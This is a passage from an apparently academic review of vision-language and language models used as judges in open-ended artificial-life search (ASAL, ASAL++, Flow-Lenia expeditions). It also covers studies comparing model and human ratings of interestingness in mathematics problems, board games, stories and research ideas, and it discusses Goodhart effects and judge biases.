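Another way to look for worlds like Conway's is to check which objects appear in them. *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata* (2026) examined 420 uncatalogued rules that support both a glider, which is a small moving pattern, and a still life, which never changes. A first screen kept the 38 rules in which random starts produced small objects like those in the Game of Life. Fourteen of these produced only blinkers, the simplest oscillating pattern, which met the criterion as written but not its intent. Requiring variety as well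 left 24 rules. This screen is much stricter than requiring a rule to rank in ASAL's top 5 per cent, but it would exclude a rule with a rich set of unfamiliar objects, which ASAL's score might find.

The illumination search kept a population of 8,192 simulations. In each round it copied 32 of them with random changes, then removed the 32 least novel, measured by average distance to their two nearest neighbours. After 100,000 rounds, Kumar and colleagues arranged the survivors in an atlas that puts similar pictures near each other. The Lenia atlas contains many forms that were new to the researchers and look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. The Boids atlas includes ordinary flocks and groups that snake or circle.

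The ASAL paper describes the Lenia atlas as organised by colour and shape, so the search partly used colour to tell creatures apart. A biologist might count some neighbouring creatures in the atlas as the same species despite their different colours.

Searching with text prompts gave mixed results. Kumar and colleagues judged the matches qualitatively good, and blamed many failures on substrates that could not produce the requested picture. In Particle Life, the search could find "a caterpillar" only when the simulation had at least 1,000 particles. Sakana AI conceded that text descriptions alone could not yet produce truly fascinating worlds.

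CLIP was also useful as a measuring instrument. When Kumar and colleagues tracked how fast the CLIP embedding of a Lenia simulation changed, the curve flattened when the simulation appeared to stop developing. A program could use this to decide when to end a run. This measurement is less exposed to Goodhart's law than a search objective is, because nobody selected the simulation for its curve.

### Evidence for human alignment

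Kumar and colleagues call several of their results human-aligned, but they report no human ratings of any simulation. Their claims rest on other evidence.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Novelty for CLIP is novelty for a human observer | Earlier research on visual similarity |
| Simulations match their prompts | CLIP's scores and the authors' inspection |
| The best-scoring automata are at the edge of chaos | The authors' inspection |
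| CLIP and DINOv2 produce more human-like diversity than raw pixels | The authors' inspection |

The earlier research measured human judgments and found that the internal features of trained networks predict which of two images people will consider more similar to a third. Those judgments don't measure interestingness, since people can agree that two pictures look different and find both dull. The images in those studies were also mostly photographs or altered photographs, which Lenia creatures don't resemble.

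For the last claim in the table, Kumar and colleagues repeated the illumination of Lenia and Boids, measuring distance with CLIP, with DINOv2 (a network trained on images without any text) and with raw pixels. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 to them, and both seemed clearly better than pixels. The networks' advantage over pixels is believable even without ratings, because moving a creature a short way across the grid changes many pixels but hardly changes what a viewer sees. CLIP's slight lead is much less certain, because the people comparing the atlases knew which method had produced each one.

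If a network trained without captions does about as well as CLIP, the atlases may depend little on the human writing in CLIP's training data and need only a reasonable measure of visual difference. ASAL would then be a better version of novelty search, and there would be less reason to think it captures what people find interesting.

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP's scores with people's ratings of how well AI-generated pictures followed their prompts. CLIP sometimes gave high scores to pictures that people rated poorly. One prompt described a fight between two knights on horseback, but the picture showed only one knight. People marked it down, but CLIP's score did not reflect the missing knight. This kind of error could affect ASAL, which used "two cells" as one of its prompts.

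*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that paintings by people and paintings by AI systems fall into separate regions of CLIP's embedding space, though CLIP was not trained to distinguish them. The paper questions the common assumption that such models extract visual information in much the way people do. A model may identify what a picture shows as a person would, yet rate its quality differently. Both studies used paintings, so they are only indirect evidence about simulations.

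### What limits exploitation

Searches that can produce arbitrary images have exploited CLIP with written words and with patterns that match many captions at once. Kumar and colleagues describe no separate defence against this, such as the random crops in CLIPDraw. ASAL is protected mainly by its substrates, most of which cannot produce arbitrary images.

Kumar and colleagues discuss the opposite extreme, a substrate with a parameter for every pixel of a video. They call it "useless for studying emergence", the process by which complex patterns arise from simple interactions. A video of 32 frames at 256 × 256 pixels has about 6.3 million colour values. A search that could set each of them could easily satisfy the open-endedness score by making 32 pictures as different from one another as CLIP can register. It could satisfy a prompt by directly drawing the object or a fooling image.

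In such a video, no frame would follow from the one before, and no part of the picture would affect its neighbours. A researcher who found a dividing cell there would learn only that one can be drawn. In a life-like automaton, by contrast, the search controls 18 yes-or-no entries. If a moving, changing population appears on the grid, the local rule must have produced it from the random start, so the researcher learns something about what local rules can do. Restricting the search to these entries makes the result informative and also prevents the search from producing most fooling images.

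The substrates in the experiments lie between these extremes. Lenia's rules have 45 parameters, but the search also set the 3,072 values of the starting pattern, a colour image of 32 × 32 cells, so nearly 99 per cent of the numbers it controlled described that image. The simulation ran for 256 steps before the prompt was applied, and a pattern that the rules could not sustain would have disappeared by then. Still, part of what looks like an organism in the last frame may have come from the starting image.

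The Lenia searches also began from a known life form. Kumar and colleagues centred the search space on a solution from Chan's *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020) and bounded the rule parameters to keep the simulations stable. Starting there was practical because random parameters in ordinary Lenia mostly lead to patterns that die out or explode. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) shows this and introduces a variant that conserves the total amount of matter.

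Starting from a living pattern gives the search a pattern to vary and keeps it near forms that a person had already picked out. It also makes the atlas weaker evidence about CLIP as a judge. The illumination search started with every parameter at zero, the centre of the space, so its first population was presumably copies of Chan's life form. Many of the later creatures may look alive because they descend from one that did, and CLIP's contribution was to spread them out.

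Kumar and colleagues applied the open-endedness objective only to the life-like automata. They left out Lenia and Boids because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there, and neural cellular automata because they suspected that these were too expressive and might not yield meaningful structure. A network with enough hidden information in each cell could in principle learn to display one unrelated pattern after another, much like the slideshow.

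These choices were sensible for finding good simulations, but they put little optimisation pressure on the score. A search through a fixed list can select any rule that CLIP overrates, but it cannot modify the rule to exploit the error further. Neural cellular automata would have been a much harder test because the search could have used gradient descent.

Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent on neural cellular automata for sequences of prompts. Those searches most resemble the earlier ones that produced fooling images, although the update rule still has to grow each picture from a small circle. The published examples look like their prompts, which suggests that the searches found more than meaningless patterns, but Kumar and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

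Sakana AI later reported open-ended simulations in Particle Life++, a new substrate whose particles can change colour during a run. A particle's colour marks its type, so changing colour also changes which particles attract it, which can create new behaviour. The new colours alter the images given to CLIP whether or not behaviour changes, so we cannot tell from the score how much of the novelty came from new interactions and how much from recolouring.

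Another way to reduce the pressure is to give the score less influence. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) presents an art-making system that measures novelty against its own past work in the same embedding space, but novelty is not a strict objective for the whole system.

### Looking alive and behaving like a living thing

CLIP embeds one still picture at a time, and when ASAL has a single prompt, it scores only the last frame. Sakana AI's examples include the prompts "a self-replicating pattern" in Lenia and "collective intelligence" in Boids. Self-replication is a process, but a picture of several similar blobs can match the phrase equally well whether one blob produced the others or they all formed separately from the starting pattern.

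A series of prompts comes closer to describing a process. For the neural cellular automata, one series was "one cell" followed by "two cells". Kumar and colleagues concluded that the resulting rule inherently enables self-replication. They showed that it also worked from a different starting state, which makes it less likely that the rule had memorised an animation. But the objective requires only that the pictures match the prompts at two moments, not that the first cell divided or that either new cell could divide again.

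Movement poses a similar problem. A creature that glides across the grid looks much the same in every frame, so the open-endedness score may barely reflect its movement, even though a viewer would notice that first. An undisturbed run cannot show resilience, because testing whether a pattern can heal requires damaging it.

Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tested behaviour directly in the same 262,144 automata that ASAL had scored. The procedure had three stages:

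1. Run each rule from random starts for 256 steps, and flag it if the number of separate patterns keeps growing or if copies of the same pattern accumulate.
2. Repeat the test on 1,000 of the flagged rules for twice as long.
3. Place one of the replicating patterns alone on an empty grid and see whether it still makes copies. Then delete single cells from it, and count the rule as a causal replicator if at least half of the deletions prevent copying.

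The first stage flagged 20,152 rules, or 7.69 per cent. Of the 1,000 rules in the second stage, 978 passed, and 203 of those passed the third. From these rates, Yin estimated that 1.56 per cent of all rules are causal replicators. Most of the rules that failed the third stage had patterns that copied themselves even with a cell missing.

Yin then compared the results of the first stage with ASAL's open-endedness scores. The rank correlation was −0.002, so rules with good scores were no more likely to support copying than rules with poor ones. Yin's explanation is that many replicating rules fill the grid with repetitive patterns, which register as monotonous in CLIP, while other rules produce varied pictures without copying anything. The best predictor of replication was how little the total number of live cells changed from one step to the next.

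The result is weaker than the figure suggests because the labels are noisy. When Yin ran 2,500 of the unflagged rules for 512 steps, 66 per cent met the original criterion. Errors on that scale could hide a modest relationship. Yin also compared ASAL's scores only with the loose first-stage labels, so the scores may still relate to the stricter kind of replication.

ASAL's formula is not presented as a way to detect self-replication, and a world can be interesting without it. But self-replication is one of the basic things living systems do, and the score would not help a researcher find it when looking for lifelike rules. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a video model. Such a model could distinguish a dividing cell from two cells that happen to be there, but it would still rely on appearances, while a test like Yin's would require intervening in the simulation.

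### Tests with human users and model users

*Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the human ratings that the ASAL paper lacks. Its system matches a swarm simulation to a prompt using CLIP and an evolutionary algorithm that tries 16 sets of parameters per generation. Ten people compared the system's results with manually tuned ones for the prompts "Jellyfish", "Galaxy" and "Eye". The system's results had higher CLIP scores and higher human ratings for all three.

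The ratings are stronger evidence than the CLIP scores, since only one of the two methods optimised those scores. In a second task, participants revised their prompts over three rounds, and both the CLIP scores and the participants' satisfaction rose. This supports using CLIP for short searches directed by a person who can reword a prompt or pick a favourite when the results go wrong. The study is small, and it does not show whether, after a long unsupervised search, people would also prefer the candidate that CLIP scores highest among many thousands.

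For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder, the website where people bred CPPN images, and replaced the users with vision-language models. The team included ASAL's first author. Ten model agents worked in parallel on a shared archive. In each session, an agent started from an archived image or a random population and chose parents from 15 images at a time for 20 generations. It then published one image with a title.

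Earle and colleagues compared the results with 9,758 images that people had published on the original site. They found the human archive more evocative and diverse, and noticed that people took larger steps between published images and arrived at sharper ones. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A comparable lineage by the models went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car.

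The team also measured the archives with embeddings. The first measure in the table reflects how closely the archive's best images match 1,824 names of ordinary objects. The others reflect how widely the images, and the captions a model wrote for them, are spread out. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| How the images were chosen | Match to object names | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
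|---|---|---|---|
| By the models | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| At random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| By the models, with a pool of 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

The models' choices made the images slightly more recognisable than random choices did, but hardly changed their variety. Giving the agents different personalities, by describing character traits in their instructions, increased both kinds of variety without reducing the match to object names.

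But when Earle and colleagues looked at the images, they found that nondescript and noisy ones had spread through the archive, and they suspected that some were adversarial, exploiting the vision models' errors. The measures of match and visual variety came from versions of SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. Noisy images can be far apart in the embedding space of such a model and still look equally dull to a person. ASAL's illumination objective also rewards this kind of distance, and it could favour similar noise in a substrate as flexible as CPPN images.

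## Artificial life with targets written by a second model: ASAL++

ASAL can search for a simulation that matches a text prompt, but a person has to write the prompt before the search starts and cannot react to what turns up along the way. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, gave the job of writing prompts to a second model. They called the method ASAL++ and tested it in Lenia. It works in a loop:

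1. A person writes the first prompt, for example "a microbe".
2. The program searches for a Lenia simulation whose pictures CLIP rates as similar to the prompt. The search algorithm, sep-CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates around its current best guess and moves the guess towards those that score well.
3. Gemma-3, a small model from Google that accepts both video and text, receives a video of the best simulation and proposes the next prompt.
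4. The program goes back to the second step with the new prompt, starting from the parameters it has just found.

Baid and colleagues built two versions of ASAL++. In Evolved Supervised Targets (EST), each new prompt replaces the old one. In Evolved Temporal Targets (ETT), each new prompt joins a list, and a single simulation must match every prompt in order, at evenly spaced moments. If all prompts count equally, the newest one determines half the score in the second round and an eighth in the eighth round.

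The loop moves on to a new target after every round, whether or not the search has reached the current one. In ETT, Gemma-3 is instructed to propose something significantly different from the earlier prompts, which are described as "ecological niches that have already been explored". Gemma-3 could detect from the video that a prompt had failed, but it is not instructed to check.

### Nine starting prompts

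Baid and colleagues ran each version from nine starting prompts, with eight rounds per run and 2,000 optimisation steps per round. Each simulation lasted 256 frames. They measured novelty with ASAL's open-endedness formula, reversed so that higher scores mean more novelty. A novelty of 0.05 means the most similar earlier frame has a similarity of 0.95. The table gives the average over the eight rounds of each run and the change from the first round to the last.

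| Starting prompt | EST average | EST change | ETT average | ETT change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pepperoni pizza | 0.058 | +0.017 | 0.057 | +0.018 |
| A slime mould | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.049 | +0.002 |
| A flower | 0.045 | +0.012 | 0.044 | +0.004 |
| The garden of Eden | 0.049 | +0.001 | 0.057 | −0.002 |
| An extraterrestrial life | 0.058 | +0.027 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| A monkey | 0.052 | +0.016 | 0.046 | +0.005 |
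| A caterpillar | 0.054 | +0.023 | 0.049 | +0.014 |
| A microbe | 0.044 | −0.012 | 0.051 | −0.003 |
| A fungus | 0.048 | +0.004 | 0.047 | −0.020 |
| Mean | 0.052 | +0.009 | 0.049 | +0.002 |

Baid and colleagues treat the first round as the baseline because, with a single human-written prompt, it is the same as ASAL. They conclude from the average rise of 0.009 that EST increases diversity. The evidence is borderline, since a t-test on the nine changes gives a p-value of about 0.05. The last simulation in each run also builds on 16,000 optimisation steps, compared with 2,000 for the first. Attributing the rise to Gemma-3's prompts would require an equally long comparison run that kept the original prompt or used randomly chosen ones.

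ETT showed no clear change. Its average is slightly below EST's, but nearly three-quarters of that gap comes from the extraterrestrial run alone.

Baid and colleagues did not score coherence. They judged it by looking at the simulations, and they report no ratings by other people. They found that ETT's stages built on one another, while EST jumped between unrelated forms. In the extraterrestrial run with EST, for instance, a purple glider from the first round had disappeared by the second, and the later rounds looked nothing like the earlier ones.

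### From "a microbe" to motility

The microbe run with ETT is the paper's main example of a coherent sequence. After the starting prompt, Gemma-3 wrote prompts for clusters and then for microbe motility, a microbe's ability to move by itself. The third round's simulation had to match all three prompts. It shows a microbe-like shape growing into separate clusters, which then move around.

Up to this point, the simulation matches the prompts. The prompts also suit Lenia, which readily produces soft round shapes that move across the grid. But CLIP rated still frames, so the score did not require the clusters to move, although a viewer can see that they do.

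The run continued for five more rounds. Over all eight rounds, its novelty score varied by about 0.002 around the average and ended 0.003 lower than it began. By this measure, the eighth simulation, which had eight prompts to satisfy in turn, changed no more over its 256 frames than the first, which had one.

### Prompts that outrun the simulation

A language model can describe a new creature whether or not Lenia can produce it. A series of increasingly rich prompts could therefore look like open-ended evolution while the simulations barely change.

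Some of the ETT results fit this description. Baid and colleagues observed that successive simulations looked alike because each new prompt had less influence than the last. In some runs all activity died out permanently, but the loop kept adding targets. In the pizza run, Gemma-3 dropped the pizza and proposed "pulsating bioluminescence". A single frame can show a bright blob but not pulsing, and nothing in Lenia corresponds to a living thing that makes light.

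Other results do not fit. The researchers judged by eye that the pictures changed a lot from round to round with EST. In the flower run with ETT, the prompts also got stuck, with Gemma-3 using the word "fragment" in the last four rounds.

The published scores don't show whether the variety is in the simulations or mostly in the prompts, because they are calculated by comparing frames within one simulation, not across simulations from different rounds. Eight copies of one simulation would score the same as eight different simulations whose frames varied equally. The tables also omit how closely each simulation matched its prompt. One test would be to ask people to match the eight simulations from a run with the eight prompts. Random guessing would get one right on average, and if people did hardly better, the variety would be mostly in the prompts.

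A simulation can fall short of its prompt because the search stopped too early. When Baid and colleagues doubled the number of steps for "the caterpillar" to 4,000, the result looked far more like a caterpillar. In other cases the limit seems to be Lenia itself, which tends to produce round, symmetrical patterns. The team also tried the variant from *Flow-Lenia*, which conserves matter so that patterns cannot vanish, but saw nothing interesting in early tests.

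The ASAL++ paper reports that Gemma-3 leaned towards biological vocabulary, and suggests that its training data may link pictures of Lenia with biology. The instruction probably contributed, because it mentions artificial life and includes a request for lifelike behaviour and a question about whether the model can recreate the evolution of life.

Baid and colleagues also had Gemma-3 propose several targets at each step, which produced branching trees of simulations. In a tree that began with "a dying star", the prompts for the first two branches differed only in the added words "high energy" or "low energy", and their final frames looked quite different. But sep-CMA-ES draws its candidates at random, so two searches with the same prompt might also have produced quite different frames. Without such a pair for comparison, it is unclear how much the added words mattered.

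### Goals for a search through Flow-Lenia

*Expedition & Expansion* (Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) also let a model write goals, but used them only occasionally, to redirect a novelty search. The program explored a version of Flow-Lenia with 235 adjustable parameters and kept every result in an archive. It started with 1,000 random simulations. Most later steps were expansions, in which the program picked an unusual simulation from the archive and mutated it. CLIP measured how unusual each simulation was from its final picture.

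Every 50 steps, the program ran an expedition instead. OpenAI's o4-mini received a list of past goals and 25 pictures from the archive, and wrote a goal of 5 to 15 words. The program then found the archived simulation closest to that goal and ran 350 rounds of sep-CMA-ES to try to bring it closer.

In one run, o4-mini asked for a jellyfish with trailing tentacles at step 1,650 and a butterfly with red wings and green dots at step 1,850. It later asked for a yin-yang symbol with red and blue halves and green dots, and at step 9,750 for a lava lamp with red blobs and green droplets in blue fluid. Five of o4-mini's six published goals from this run mention red or green, although the objects are all different. Goals tended to become longer and more complex as the archive grew. The search reached simple geometric goals more easily than goals taken from nature, and the geometric goals also led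 to larger groups of descendants.

This is closer to direct evidence of a gap between described and realised novelty, although Khajehabdollahi and colleagues don't report a success rate for either kind of goal. They also concede that the goals under the varied wording stayed largely the same throughout a run, as if they came from a fixed generator.

Missing a goal matters less here than in ASAL++, because an expedition can still succeed by finding something new. The archive records the simulation that the search found, and the next expansions build on it. Simulations descended from expeditions made up 42.2 per cent of the final archive on average, although a run had only 179 expeditions in 10,000 steps. If parents had been selected at random, their share would have been about 4.6 per cent.

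Expeditions also increased the archive's diversity, as measured with both CLIP and DINO, an image network trained without text. But the comparison with plain novelty search was by number of steps, and each expedition tested 5,600 simulations in about three minutes, while each expansion tested one in about a second. Over a whole run, expeditions added roughly a million simulations to the 10,000 or so that novelty search tried. More time alone might not have helped novelty search much, because it had levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Expeditions towards a fixed list of hand-written goals might have worked as well as those towards o4-mini's goals, but Khajehabdollahi and colleagues did not test this.

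Khajehabdollahi and colleagues tested what happens when the search selects more strongly for CLIP's novelty score. The program picked parents with a probability proportional to novelty raised to a power α. If one simulation is 10 per cent more novel than another, it is 1.1 times as likely to become a parent when α is 1, about 1.5 times when α is 4, and about 2.4 times when α is 9. Raising α to 4 produced more varied archives. Above 4, diversity kept rising when measured with CLIP but collapsed when measured with a second network, DINO, so CLIP's scores alone would not have revealed the problem. They call this novelty hacking, and it is what Goodhart's law predicts when optimisation pressure increases.

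### Captions more varied than the pictures

Earle and colleagues' recreation of Picbreeder also gave different results on two measures. With a pool of 1,000 personalities, the models' archive was about as varied as the human one in its captions (0.734 against 0.730) but less varied visually (0.665 against 0.681).

The noisy images, usually busy grey patterns, made up 10 to 20 per cent of the archive in that setting and were almost absent from the others. Their captions may have differed because the captioning model had to find something to describe in each pattern. Earle and colleagues suggest checking this by captioning the same image several times. If the descriptions disagree, part of the measured variety comes from the captioning.

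Requiring agents to explain how their published image was new did not help much either. In the setting that did this, the agents could also see their whole session. Their archive was no more varied than the default one by its captions (0.697 against 0.696), and less varied visually (0.595 against 0.614). The longer history may also have hurt the agents, so the request to explain did not necessarily cause the drop in visual variety.

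### Goals a program can check

The gap between description and result is easy to measure when goals are numbers. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained an agent called CARL to intervene in Lenia while a simulation runs, by adding or removing a little matter in one spot. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Expedition & Expansion*, but this time no language model wrote the goals. At the start of each episode, the program drew a target for the total amount of matter on the grid, a cost for each intervention and one of 85 Lenia rules. The agent's reward at each step was:

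reward = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c × (1 if the agent intervenes, otherwise 0)

M is the amount of matter, τ the target, N the number of cells and c the penalty for an intervention. The grid had 4,096 cells, so missing the target by 41 units carries a penalty of about 0.1. At the highest value of c used in training, 0.2, a single intervention carries the same penalty as missing the target by 164 units for one step. The agent therefore does best if it creates a pattern that keeps the right amount of matter by itself.

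Such patterns are often solitons, compact forms that hold together and may move, although the reward isn't defined in terms of them. To count solitons, the researchers ran each final state for 5,000 more steps without the agent and checked that some matter remained but filled less than a tenth of the grid's capacity. The agent often produced solitons when the target was between 100 and 150, and their mass corresponded well to the target. It produced almost none when the target was very low.

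Because |M − τ| measures how far each run misses its target, a run cannot appear to succeed on its descriptions alone. However, CARL can pursue only quantities that its designers included, so it cannot be given a jellyfish as a target. Numerical goals can also omit something the researcher wants. When the target was high, the agent often made several separate solitons whose combined mass was right, which satisfies the goal as written. A researcher who wanted one large creature would have to add that requirement to the reward.

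## How closely model judgments of interestingness match human ones

Judgments of interestingness can be checked only by asking people, whereas a program can measure how much matter is on a Lenia grid. Most systems that use a foundation model as a judge rely on *OMNI*'s premise that these models have learned human notions of interestingness from their training data. Several studies have since compared human and model judgments directly, without running a search.

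### Mathematics problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Each person rated ten of 18 problems for interestingness and difficulty, from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Eight of the problems came from American school competitions, eight were handwritten variants of these, and two were controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems, in most cases 20 times each.

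The researchers measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's average ratings account for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models, and Mistral's models had the highest values. When the participants were split into two halves, the R² between the two halves' average ratings was 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average human rating about as well as one group of people predicted another's.

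This is the strongest direct support for OMNI's premise, but it is based on 18 problems. The confidence interval for the human figure runs from 0.53 to 0.87. The set also includes a trivial sum that any judge should recognise as dull, which probably raised every correlation.

The models also linked interestingness to difficulty much more closely than people did. The R² between a person's interestingness and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47, compared with about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. A search that used one of these models as its judge might produce harder and harder problems without making them more interesting.

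Most models did not reproduce the spread of human answers. Mishra and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the ratings in one set would have to move to match another set. If everyone in one group rated a problem 50, and another group was split evenly between 20 and 80, the distance would be 30.

| Compared with people's ratings | Average distance |
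|---|---|
| Other people (one half of the participants against the other) | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |
| Best pool (three Mistral models and o3) | 9.1 |

Unsurprisingly, 20 answers from one model vary less than the answers of dozens of people. Pooling different models removed much of this difference. Pools chosen on some of the problems did equally well on the rest, which suggests that the best pool's result was not just luck from selecting among more than 4,000 combinations.

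Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how important various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. For every factor, the competitors' answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers per factor, even when asked 50 times.

The last part of the study is the most relevant to search. Three models wrote 90 problems that were meant to be interesting, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated a selection. People found some of these problems much more interesting than others, but the models were poor at predicting which. The best model reached a correlation of 0.336 (an R² of about 0.11), which could be due to chance. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems did not agree better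 with them about model-written ones.

One possible reason is that the two groups of problems differ. They formed separate clusters when the researchers embedded them, and the model-written set contained nothing as obviously dull as 28 + 13. A judge in a search is in the same position, because it chooses among program-made candidates that are all meant to be good.

### Board games and short stories

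Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, ran a similar comparison on 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of noughts and crosses. More than 450 people took part. About 20 people judged each game on each of two questions before playing it, how it was likely to end and how much fun it would be. They could define fun as they liked.

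Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings of fun poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but the more advanced ones were not consistently closer to people's ratings. When predicting how games would end, successive OpenAI models came closer to human answers up to o3, but GPT-5's answers were further from human ones and closer to the mathematically correct result. The participants were novices who misjudged some games. A model that analyses games better than they do no longer shares their mistakes, so it can be a worse guide to what people think.

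Collins and colleagues also checked which qualities six models mentioned when they reasoned about how fun a game was. The models discussed how challenging the game was and how much strategy it allowed in nearly every answer, but mentioned novelty in only 48 to 74 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

For stories, people and a language model agreed least about surprise. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared their scores for the same human-written stories using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of stories in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The value was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.31 means that the rankings agree on about 65 per cent of pairs, and a τ of 0.01 means that they agree on about half, as they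 would by chance. The low value for surprise matters because a judge of interestingness has to notice when something is unexpected.

### Disagreement between people

Disagreement among people limits how closely any judge can match them. In the mathematics study, two halves of the participants agreed at an R² of 0.72. A model can score higher than this because the average over all participants is more reliable than the average over either half. By the standard formula, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.92. The best model scored 0.78, so it has some room to improve.

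Averages also hide differences in taste. For some of the board games, people's ratings of fun formed two clusters, and most models failed to predict this. Suppose half the raters give a game 90 and the other half give it 10, while everyone gives a second game 50. Both games average 50, so a judge that predicts the average perfectly would score them the same. A search for interesting things would probably do better to keep the first game, because some people love it.

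Because people disagree, the tiny differences in score by which QDAIF chose between texts also say little about which text readers would prefer.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Readers can judge a story once it is finished, but a search often requires judging whether something is promising before anyone has tried it. Two linked studies of research ideas tested how well such early judgments work.

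For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 natural language processing researchers each write an idea for a project on prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. Across 298 reviews, they rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

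The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, and about 5 per cent remained after near-duplicates were removed. Claude then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. To test this ranking method, Si and colleagues had Claude compare accepted and rejected papers from a machine learning conference. It picked the accepted paper 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When one of the researchers chose the 49 best ideas by hand, 17 were also among the 49 selected by Claude's ranking. That overlap is probably far more than chance would produce, but the researcher and Claude still disagreed on most of their choices.

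Conference acceptance also depends on much more than how interesting a paper is. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and emphasize novelty less than expert reviews do.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one idea, assigned at random within a preferred topic. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the model 24. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing the source of each idea, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

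| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended lower on every measure, although with 43 projects these final differences were not significant.

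The reviews suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and one said that an idea would be exciting if the results showed significant improvement. Afterwards they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Some of the model's proposals had also promised more than the researchers could deliver. One reviewer had praised a plan to consult native speakers, but the researcher who carried out the project used a language-model judge instead. Six of the model's ideas had a human evaluation replaced in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those ideas.

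Selection may explain part of the drop. Each person submitted one idea, while the model's ideas had ranked highest among roughly 200 on the same topic. If features such as an ambitious plan both raised a proposal's rank and impressed the reviewers, selection would have favoured ideas that looked better than they were. The study cannot separate this effect from a general weakness in the model's ideas.

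People made all the ratings in the table, so the errors in the first round were human errors. On the overall measure, the correlation between an idea's scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement, it was −0.32 and 0.21. With so few ideas, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. A model that reproduced the experts' first ratings perfectly would have been little help in finding the projects that turned out well. Agreement with people is therefore too low a standard for judgments of promise, which have to be tested against later results.

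### Length, order, tone and the judge's own style

Researchers usually test a judge for bias by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. Each model chose the better of two answers to a question. The researchers subtracted the verdicts that changed when they resent the same prompt, so the figures measure bias and not inconsistency.

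Position bias, the best-known bias in model judges, has almost disappeared in the 2026 models. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of their verdicts, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for the two older models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 models penalise them, and all five chose the better answer less often when it was padded. Earlier tests mostly padded the worse answer, so a judge that penalises padding would have looked accurate. Judges that also handle images may differ. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some of them strongly favoured longer responses, and that length affected them more than order did. A designer therefore cannot assume that a search will drift towards long or short texts without testing the particular judge.

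In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 models often changed their verdicts when an answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and they were no more resistant than the older models. Adding an invented citation to the better answer also swayed them. The tone rewrites may have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable. The tone tests used questions about mathematics and science, where a fearful tone is out of place, and a model judging horror stories might react differently.

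A search might also exploit any bias judges have toward confident wording. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests this bias, one of seven it covers, on 500 questions by making the wrong answers sound more confident and the correct ones less confident. The self-praising stories in the QDAIF experiments suggest that a search can find this kind of weakness, at least with an older judge.

Many judges also favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. *MM-JudgeBias* still found it in recent models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that extends the bias to text from similar models and links it to familiarity, a preference for text the judge can easily predict. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. It is a risk in open-ended search when one model both writes and judges, as GPT-4 did with QDAIF's poems. If the judge scores familiar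 text higher, it favours less novel work.

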